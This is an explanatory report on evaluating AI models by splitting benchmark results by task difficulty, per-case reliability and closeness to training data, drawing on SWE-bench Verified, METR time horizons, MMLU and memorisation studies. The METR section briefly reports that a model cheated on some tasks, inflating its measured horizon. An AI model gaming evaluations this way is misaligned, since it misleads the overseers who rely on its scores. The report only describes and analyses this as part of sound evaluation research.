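A question's subject, such as business ethics, was about four times as informative about its difficulty as all nine features together. Most of the variation in difficulty remains unexplained, possibly because difficulty depends on whether a model has learned a particular fact, and how often that fact occurs in the training data can't be predicted from the question's wording.

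A feature's effect on difficulty can also depend on the field. Questions with a higher density of names were harder in science and mathematics subjects, but name density made no difference in other subjects. It was the only one of the nine features whose effect clearly differed between the two groups after the strictest statistical corrections.

Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes two abilities, reasoning and factual recall, and gives more weight to recall. The evidence that these abilities are distinct is thin. They used science and mathematics subjects to represent reasoning, although, as they note, college biology needs a lot of recall and formal logic is in the other group. The models' estimated abilities in the two groups also correlated at 0.965.

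They also warn that the average is a poor way to choose a model for scientific work, because 22% of the top 50 models on the whole test are not in the top 50 on science and mathematics. That is a real problem for users, but it is little evidence about reasoning. When models were ranked on random sets of questions of the same size instead, 14% of the top 50 dropped out, and on random sets of whole subjects, 22% did. Rankings on any small part of MMLU would probably differ from the average ranking about as much.

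Guessing can distort results when a multiple-choice test is split by difficulty, because a model that does equally well on easy and hard questions may just be guessing at both. In Paquin and Jain's data, stronger models seemed to lose much more accuracy than weaker ones as questions required more reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the effect of reasoning depth. But guessing gives 25% on a question with four options, so a weak model has little accuracy left to lose. Simulated data with no real difference in this effect between strong and weak models produced an even stronger correlation of −0.90. When Paquin and Jain built guessing into the equation, only a small effect remained.

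### Coding tasks by the time a person needs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of a problem, usually a bug, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened the candidate tasks, three per task, and estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write each solution.

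Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers estimated 39% of the tasks would take under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and about 8% between one and four hours. They expected only three tasks to take longer. Tasks with longer estimates also had larger original fixes, which changed an average of 5 lines for tasks under 15 minutes, 14 for tasks between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 for tasks between one and four hours.

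Measured times match the labels less well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix six of the issues. Four were labeled as taking under 15 minutes but took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to reject the labels, and engineers who don't know a project will take longer than the estimates assume.

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench but 33.2% of the Verified version. When OpenAI split the results by difficulty, the success rate had also risen within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, so a larger share of easy tasks can't fully explain the increase. The rise within bands fits OpenAI's account that it had removed impossible tasks from every band.

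Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results by difficulty band for 88 combinations of model and software set-up, up to September 2026. The models below all used the same simple set-up.

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 96.2% |
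| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89% | 78% | 43% | 33% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% | 54.4% |

For the older models, the time estimates predict success well. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% of the shortest tasks but only 14% of those that take one to four hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference has disappeared. The last band contains only three tasks, so one task changes a model's score on it by 33 percentage points.

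Claude Opus 5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25 points on the shortest tasks, 49 on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 76 on tasks of one to four hours. But most of its overall lead of 42.6 points comes from the middle group, which makes up 52.2% of the benchmark and contributes 0.522 × 49 = 25.6 points. Tasks of one to four hours make up only 8.4% of the benchmark, so they contribute 0.084 × 76 = 6.4 points.

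### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the test

In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on the benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.
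- In 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. Epoch AI, the research group that published their estimate, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

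OpenAI also found signs of memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then prompted one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions.

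These findings change what a score near 100% means. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test. If Vals AI used the same hidden tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some of the missing details, or it may have remembered them from the original fixes. Part of the rise in scores on the hardest tasks may therefore come from closeness to the training data, and the time bands alone can't show how much.

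OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. A later audit by OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

### METR's time horizon

Instead of sorting tasks into a few bands, an evaluator can draw a curve of success against human solving time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses such a curve to define a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. How long the model itself takes doesn't matter. METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

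1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task several times (about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*).
3. METR fits the curve log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the time at which p is one half, which is t = 2^(α/β).

This is the Rasch model with human time in place of difficulty. If t is in minutes, α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same model should solve 77% of tasks that take a person 64 minutes and 23% of those that take 17 hours. Its 80% horizon is only 52 minutes, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably do tasks that take a person four hours.

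The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then compared it with human time. The two agreed well overall, but difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Curves that allowed for this flat stretch predicted held-out results better.

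Horizons have grown quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

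Estimates for the longest tasks are much less certain than those for short ones. Before the update, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The human times for long tasks are also more often guesses, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

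The scoring rule can matter even more. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

Two tasks that take a person equally long can also differ in difficulty for a model. The November update added tasks that require judgement and that a program can't easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

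Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam estimated those horizons from a separate index of AI capabilities. But gaps this large also suggest human time is a good measure of difficulty only among tasks of a similar kind.

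### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Splitting results by difficulty can also reveal changes that an average hides. On some older tests, accuracy stayed flat as models got larger and then rose suddenly, which researchers called an emergent ability. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) looked for an explanation by sorting questions by difficulty, using 56 language models and six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU.

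They needed a finer measure than right or wrong, so they scored each answer as −(p − 1)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option. A model scores 0 if it is certain of the right answer, −1 if it is certain of a wrong one, and −0.56 if it gives four options equal probability.

As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out. For example, if the easy half of a test goes from −0.40 to −0.30 while the hard half goes from −0.60 to −0.70, the average stays at −0.50. The sudden improvement came when scores on the easy questions started rising again.

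One of their hard questions suggests why a larger model might do worse. It asks which way heat doesn't flow without external energy. The smaller models tended to miss the "doesn't" and preferred the opposite answer. A model that understands everything except the negation will do worse than one that guesses. Their example of an easy question asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Many people would probably find that harder than the heat question.

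Wu and Lo measured difficulty by the average scores of the models below the size at which accuracy took off, then drew curves for those same models. This is a problem because their hard questions are by definition the ones on which these models did badly, partly by bad luck, so regression to the mean could account for some of the later recovery.

Wu and Lo's forecasts provide some independent support. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using results from only the smaller models, and averaged the two to predict the scores of larger ones. On three tests, this predicted the sudden rise better than a single curve fitted to overall accuracy. However, they had already seen where the rise began, and they chose the shapes of the curves to match the observed pattern. Nobody has shown that current models, which are far larger and have much more post-training, follow the same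 pattern.

### How long does a hard mathematics problem stay hard?

Tier 4 is the hardest of the four levels of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

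If all the problems were equally hard and the revision changed little, this rise would be about 6.6 units of ability under the Rasch model. That is more than twice the gap between the strong and weak models in the earlier example, and it happened in 14 months. A low score on "hard" problems should therefore be reported with its date. Labels based on a panel's failures go out of date as the panel does, but a task that takes a person four hours will still take about four hours next year, at least if the person works without AI.

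Open problems in mathematics are an unusually demanding test because human experts have already tried to solve them and failed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

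djbinder split the results on the top 300 problems by type to check some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single examples that refute a conjecture. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so there was no sign of an excess.

This split gives each type's share of the successes. It doesn't give AI's success rate on each type, which also requires the number of failed attempts, and people rarely publish that. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is a partial exception. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt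 each.

The model made progress on roughly 9% of the 4,000 open problems it tried, and completely solved fewer than that. This average hides differences in difficulty, since some of the problems have resisted generations of mathematicians and others may have had little attention. Splitting the 9% by difficulty would require a rating for every problem, including the 3,600 or so on which the model made no progress.

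## When does a middling success rate conceal two different groups of cases?

Suppose models E and F both score 50%, but E has an even chance of solving each test case, while F always solves half of the cases and never solves the rest. F's per-case success rates are bimodal, meaning they cluster at two values, here 0 and 100%. Success is graded when many cases have rates in between.

Most published scores come from one attempt per case, which can't distinguish E from F, because both succeed on about half the cases. The variance of the outcomes doesn't help either. A single outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), or 0.25 for both models. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this variance is a sum:

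p(1 − p) = average of ρ(1 − ρ) + variance of ρ

Here ρ is the model's true success rate on a case, and p is the average of ρ over all cases. The average of ρ(1 − ρ) measures luck within cases, the variance of ρ measures differences between cases, and the two add up to p(1 − p). This total is 0.25 for both E and F, but it comes entirely from luck in E and entirely from differences between cases in F. With only one attempt per case, we can estimate the total but not its two parts.

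Repeating the test separates the two models, because F gets the same result as before on every case, while E's result changes on about half of them. The chance of at least one success in k attempts at a case is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ, and the chance that all k attempts succeed is ρᵏ. Pass@k and pass^k are the averages of these two chances over all cases.

| | At least one success in 5 attempts | Five successes in 5 attempts |
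|---|---|---|
| Model E | 97% | 3% |
| Model F | 50% | 50% |

Putting the overall average p into these formulas, instead of applying them to each case and then averaging the results, treats every model as if it were E.

### Plotting the success rate of each case

A model with a 50% success rate may pass every case about half the time, or it may always pass half the cases and never pass the rest. To tell which, an evaluator can run each case many times and draw a histogram of the success rates for each case. With enough attempts, the first pattern produces a single hump around 50% and the second produces bars at 0% and 100%. A simpler summary counts the cases that the model never, sometimes and always passed. In *Bank-World* (2026), for example, an Opus model attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. It never passed 8 of them, sometimes passed 11 and always passed 6.

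Too few attempts per case make the histogram look more two-peaked than the true success rates are. With one attempt, every case scores 0 or 100%, so every model looks like F. If the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then with N attempts per case, all N + 1 possible numbers of successes are equally likely. A third of the cases therefore score 0 or 100% with five attempts, and about a tenth do with 20.

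A case that fails every time may still be solvable. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed all eight attempts at 83 of 128 tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing eight attempts in a row. When two modified versions of the agent made eight attempts at each of the 83 tasks, they solved seven at least once. At 95% confidence, the true success rate for a case with no successes could still be as high as 45% after five attempts, 31% after eight and 14% after 20.

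### Coding agents often pass every time or fail every time

The largest analysis of this kind is Al-Haque and Johnson's *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026). They used a public collection of 258,000 attempts at 51,000 programming tasks, all by one agent built on the Qwen3-Coder-480B model. After they excluded tasks they couldn't process, 45,769 remained, with an average of 4.8 attempts each and an average success rate of 59.3%.

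| Result over all attempts at a task | Share of tasks | Expected share if every task had a 59.3% chance (5 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Always passed | 49.8% | 7% |
| Mixed | 17.7% | 92% |
| Always failed | 32.5% | 1% |

The agent is much more like F than E. The exact shares are uncertain because tasks had only 4.8 attempts on average. A task with a true success rate of 80% passes all five of five attempts about a third of the time, and a task with a single attempt can never count as mixed. But chance can't explain most of the pattern. The success rates of individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.455, close to the maximum of 0.491 possible with this average success rate. If every task had 4.8 attempts, roughly four fifths of the variance p(1 − p) would come from differences between tasks.

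Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran more attempts on fewer tasks, testing several agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table compares two models' results with what each model would have scored if it were like E or F.

| | Devstral-2: at least one success in 5 | Devstral-2: five successes in 5 | DeepSWE-preview: at least one success in 5 | DeepSWE-preview: five successes in 5 |
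|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every task (like E) | 99.4% | 10.3% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Observed | 76.2% | 49.1% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Every task always or never solved (like F) | 63.5% | 63.5% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

Both models fall between the extremes, so luck decided their results on some tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues describe one such task, on which two runs of Qwen3-32B produced identical reasoning for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. The runs diverged even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls random variation in its output, to zero.

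### Similar averages with opposite patterns

Whether a middling success rate conceals two different groups of cases depends on the model as well as the test. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed.

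| Model | Average | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | Chance that a retry succeeds after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | about 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | about 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | about 9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | about 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 | about 28% |

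GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but Astra gave the same result in all 20 attempts on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi did so on only a fifth. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ in a similar way. Success is clearly a matter of degree for Kimi, GPT-5.4 and Qwen. These patterns may also depend on reasoning effort, which Li and colleagues set to medium for most of the models.

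The last column shows why this matters to a user. If attempts are independent, the chance that a second attempt succeeds after the first has failed is

average of ρ(1 − ρ) / (1 − p)

This gives 50% for E and 0% for F. The values in the table follow from the averages and standard errors that Li and colleagues report. For the agent that Al-Haque and Johnson studied, the same calculation gives about 11%, far below its average success rate of 59.3%. A failure is strong evidence that the task belongs to the group the agent can't solve, so trying again will rarely help.

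Even when the same case can fail on one attempt and succeed on another, the user has to notice the failure before retrying. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed something and finished normally, with no error in the last response from its tools. A failed attempt at a refund may also leave wrong records behind, so the next attempt doesn't start afresh.

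If a model solves many tasks only some of the time, developers can raise its average by making it more consistent. Further training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on these tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%, but Milletarì and Kundu found that the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. They conclude that the training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

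### Two peaks don't always mean two kinds of case

A two-peaked histogram of success rates can come from one continuous range of difficulty. In the Rasch model, the success rate on a case is between 5% and 95% only if the case's difficulty is within about three units of the model's ability. If difficulties are spread evenly over 20 units, with the model's ability in the middle, 71% of cases fall outside that band. The histogram then has two tall peaks, even though the cases differ only in difficulty. A more capable model would solve many of the cases in the lower peak.

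Something like this seems to have happened on SWE-bench Verified. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared the results of 19 agents and found 55 tasks that none had solved. In the Vals AI results described earlier, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 40 of those 55. It may have solved some of them by remembering solutions, given what OpenAI's audit found.

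Pooling results from different agents doesn't replace repeated attempts by one agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that 83% of tasks were solved by some agents and failed by others. Suppose each agent always solved the same half of the tasks and always failed the rest, but the half differed from agent to agent. Pooling their results would give tasks intermediate success rates, even though no agent would gain anything from a retry.

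### Finding what separates the groups

When retries don't help, a user needs a way to recognise the failing cases in advance. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example from chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a program that detects collapsed lungs and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

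| | All collapsed lungs | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share of the program's alarms that were correct | not given | 90% | 60% |

The AUC is the chance that the program gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Drains were visible in 80% of the cases, which kept the overall result high. The program did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If all three were calculated with the same images without the condition, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so either those images or the share of cases with drains must have differed.

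Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unlabelled groups hidden strata. They describe three ways to find them: labelling likely subgroups in advance, reviewing mistakes, and clustering the cases automatically. On the images of collapsed lungs, simple clustering produced one group with many errors, in which 17% of the images showed a drain, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. Clustering separated the subgroups poorly in a set of bone and joint X-rays. Automatic methods are useful because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, the groups that matter clinically don't always match the information developers have about each image.

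Later work supports the finding about drains. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced it on the same collection of X-rays, using drain labels from a separate detection program. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) validated earlier findings on such shortcuts and published more drain labels. In 2026, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* studied the problem in a model trained on medical images and text, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* aimed to reduce the effect.

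Programming tasks that need only small changes and little time aren't always easy for agents. Of the 55 tasks that no agent solved in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 12 needed changes to ten lines or fewer in a single file, and the benchmark labeled all 12 as taking under an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures to gaps in the agents' understanding of software architecture and of the subject matter. Faulty tests could also explain some of them.

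Al-Haque and Johnson had more success with 54 features combined. Their program predicted whether the agent would solve a task at least once, with an AUC of 0.863 on tasks the program hadn't trained on. The strongest predictors were the number of lines the correct fix deletes, the number of separate places it changes, and the distance between them. A user can't know these before somebody has written the fix. But the size and layout of the code repository predicted success almost as well on their own (0.839), while the wording of the task was a weak predictor (0.599).

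The repository result may be too optimistic for a user with a new project. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data by task, not by repository, and each repository had about 29 tasks. The program could therefore have learned which repositories were hard for this agent, instead of what makes a repository hard. Testing it on repositories it had never seen would settle which it had learned.

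## Does a lower score on distant cases show that the model memorised?

A low score on far cases doesn't prove that the model memorised, even though memorisation is the obvious explanation when the model does well on near ones. Far cases can also be harder, involve rarer facts or come with vaguer instructions, any of which would lower the score of a model that had memorised nothing.

Suppose closeness has no effect at all, and a model solves 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the near cases and 20% of the far cases are easy, the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% on near cases and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42% on far ones. Difficulty alone produces this 36-point gap. Splitting the cases both ways shows this, here with 100 near and 100 far cases:

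| | Near cases | Far cases |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Within each level of difficulty, the gap is gone. A regression can make the same correction:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × near + c × easy

Here p is the chance of success, "near" is 1 for near cases and 0 for far ones, and "easy" is 1 for easy cases and 0 for hard ones. If the evaluator leaves out the last term, b is 1.59, which means near cases have 4.9 times the odds of success that far cases have. With both terms, b is 0. A regression is more practical than a table when difficulty is a continuous measure, such as minutes of human work, or when there are several confounders.

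Both methods need enough near cases that are hard and far cases that are easy. With only 20 of each, the estimated effect of closeness has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so these 200 cases couldn't rule out an effect of 10 points.

They also need good difficulty labels. If 20% of the labels in this example were wrong, the model would score 86% on near cases labelled easy and 60% on far ones. For cases labelled hard, it would score 60% on near cases and 34% on far ones. A gap of about 26 points would reappear in both rows, even though closeness has no effect.

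Human solving time is a safer measure of difficulty than other models' failures, which can cause the opposite error. If those models trained on the same near copies, near cases look easy because they are close to the training data. Adjusting for difficulty then removes part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

### What would happen without the training example?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation by asking how the model would have done without the example. For example i in a training set S,

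mem(i) = P(correct on i after training on S) − P(correct on i after training on S without i)

The probabilities average over the random variation between training runs. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 90% of the time without it, mem is only 0.05, so training on the example made little difference. If the second figure is 10%, mem is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting an example as memorised when mem is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

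Whether a low score on distant cases reflects memorisation depends on how the model's performance on an example changes when that example is left out of the training data. Because this compares performance on the same example, the difference can't arise from one group of cases being harder than another. It also shows how much of the model's success would remain if it had not trained on the example.

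For a test case that is not in the training data, the equivalent is the influence of a training example, meaning how much the chance of success on the test case changes when that example is removed from training. Feldman and Zhang estimated this for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). At least one memorised training image raised the chance of success by 15 percentage points or more for 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had that effect.

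Measuring this directly for 50,000 training examples, with a standard error below 0.1 for each, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data and, for every example, compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They could use the same models for all the examples, but still needed 2,000 models for ImageNet.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text. They trained 400 small language models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Memorisation was low for the easiest texts, which the models predicted well even without training on them, and for the hardest, which they predicted badly even after training on them. Doing the same for a leading model would mean training it hundreds of times.

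Closeness is much easier to measure than memorisation, but it is a different quantity. An evaluator can calculate it from the data alone, so two models with the same training data have the same near cases, even if one memorises far more than the other. One measure can also rise as the other falls. Among documents with near-duplicates in the training data, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that those with more duplicates had lower memorisation scores (a correlation of −0.39). Removing one copy changes little when others remain. To find out whether a model depends on having seen a benchmark question in any form, an evaluator would have to remove all the copies together.

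### Changing the training data

Some less demanding designs, such as copying the closest training pose and redocking, come closer to Feldman's definition than a split does, but neither of these two changes what the model trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues changed the training data by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates.

In *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) changed a model's training data and also split its test results by closeness to that data. They trained BART, a small language model, on a collection of question-answering datasets. They trained a second version on the same collection plus two synthetic datasets that teach simple numerical reasoning, such as working out which football team had the fewest yards. They expected this to help on DROP, a reading test that requires numerical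 reasoning, but not on tests of other skills.

Each pair of test and training questions received a similarity score of up to 100, which averaged the similarity of the questions and the similarity of their answers. A test question counted as far, or "unmemorisable", if its best match scored below 60 and the answers to the two questions had no words in common. The table gives average scores out of 100 over three training runs.

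| Test | All questions: before | After | Far questions: before | After | Number of far questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (numerical reading) | 40.2 | 46.5 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 652 |
| ROPES (reasoning about a described situation) | 41.2 | 51.9 | 41.9 | 52.6 | 197 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 57.3 | 56.6 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 759 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 63.5 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 588 |
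| CommonsenseQA | 55.6 | 55.4 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 129 |
| QASC (science) | 37.7 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 99 |

On questions far from the training data, only the gains on DROP (3.8 points) and ROPES (10.7 points) were statistically significant. Hartill and colleagues report these as relative gains of 9.0% and 25.7%. The questions were the same before and after the data was added, so their difficulty can't explain the gains. The added data contained nothing similar enough to copy, so the model seems to have learned a skill.

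On DROP, the gain was 3.8 points on the far questions, and the figures imply a gain of about 7 points on the rest. Copying may explain some of that difference, or the far questions may be harder to improve on. On ROPES, there was no difference in gain. The added data resembled DROP in vocabulary and in the reasoning it required, so this is evidence of generalisation within a type of question, but little evidence about entirely new types.

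Memorisation can also lower the score on near cases. In earlier work that Hartill and colleagues describe, removing near-duplicates from the training data improved a model's results on test questions that shared words with the removed examples but had different answers.

### Changing the question

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to check for memorisation, but they can edit the test questions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how to interpret the results. If a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that relies on memory tends to repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons adapts its answer. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, only the model that relies on memory should score lower.

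Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used the first kind of edit. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the days add up and there is no trick. The researchers gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

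| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' lower scores on them. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

Another test links the errors to memory. The team gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and checked how closely it could recite the rest. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they could recite, but less likely to solve the altered versions of those riddles (odds ratios of 1.43 and 0.76). If the recited riddles had merely been easier, we would expect better results on both versions.

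The size of the effect may differ in ordinary use, because the models answered without their extended reasoning modes and gave only a one-sentence explanation. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on most altered riddles, while every other model still looked for one on more than a third of its attempts.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability puzzles, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Disguising classic paradoxes while keeping the mathematics the same lowered accuracy by more than 20% on average. The models without step-by-step reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle behind the disguise, so the test may understate how much familiarity helps.

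One of their puzzles reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors. Here the three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door with a sheep behind it, and it is the ordinary one. This always happens if the contestant has picked the valuable sheep, happens half the time if they have picked the car, and never happens if they have picked the ordinary sheep. The chance that the valuable sheep is behind the contestant's door is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models gave the classic answer, which is to switch.

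*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of error in models from 2024 and early 2025. The best of them were almost perfect on 25 classic logic puzzles but did much worse on 149 variants with different answers, often repeating the original puzzle's solution.

An edit can also make a question harder, so difficulty becomes a confounder again. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to graduate economics problems without changing the answers, and accuracy fell by about 12 points, whether or not a model reasoned by default. The paper takes this as a sign that scores depend partly on familiar wording. But a red herring might distract a student who had never seen the problem, and a human comparison like the one for riddles would help distinguish reliance on familiar wording from added difficulty.

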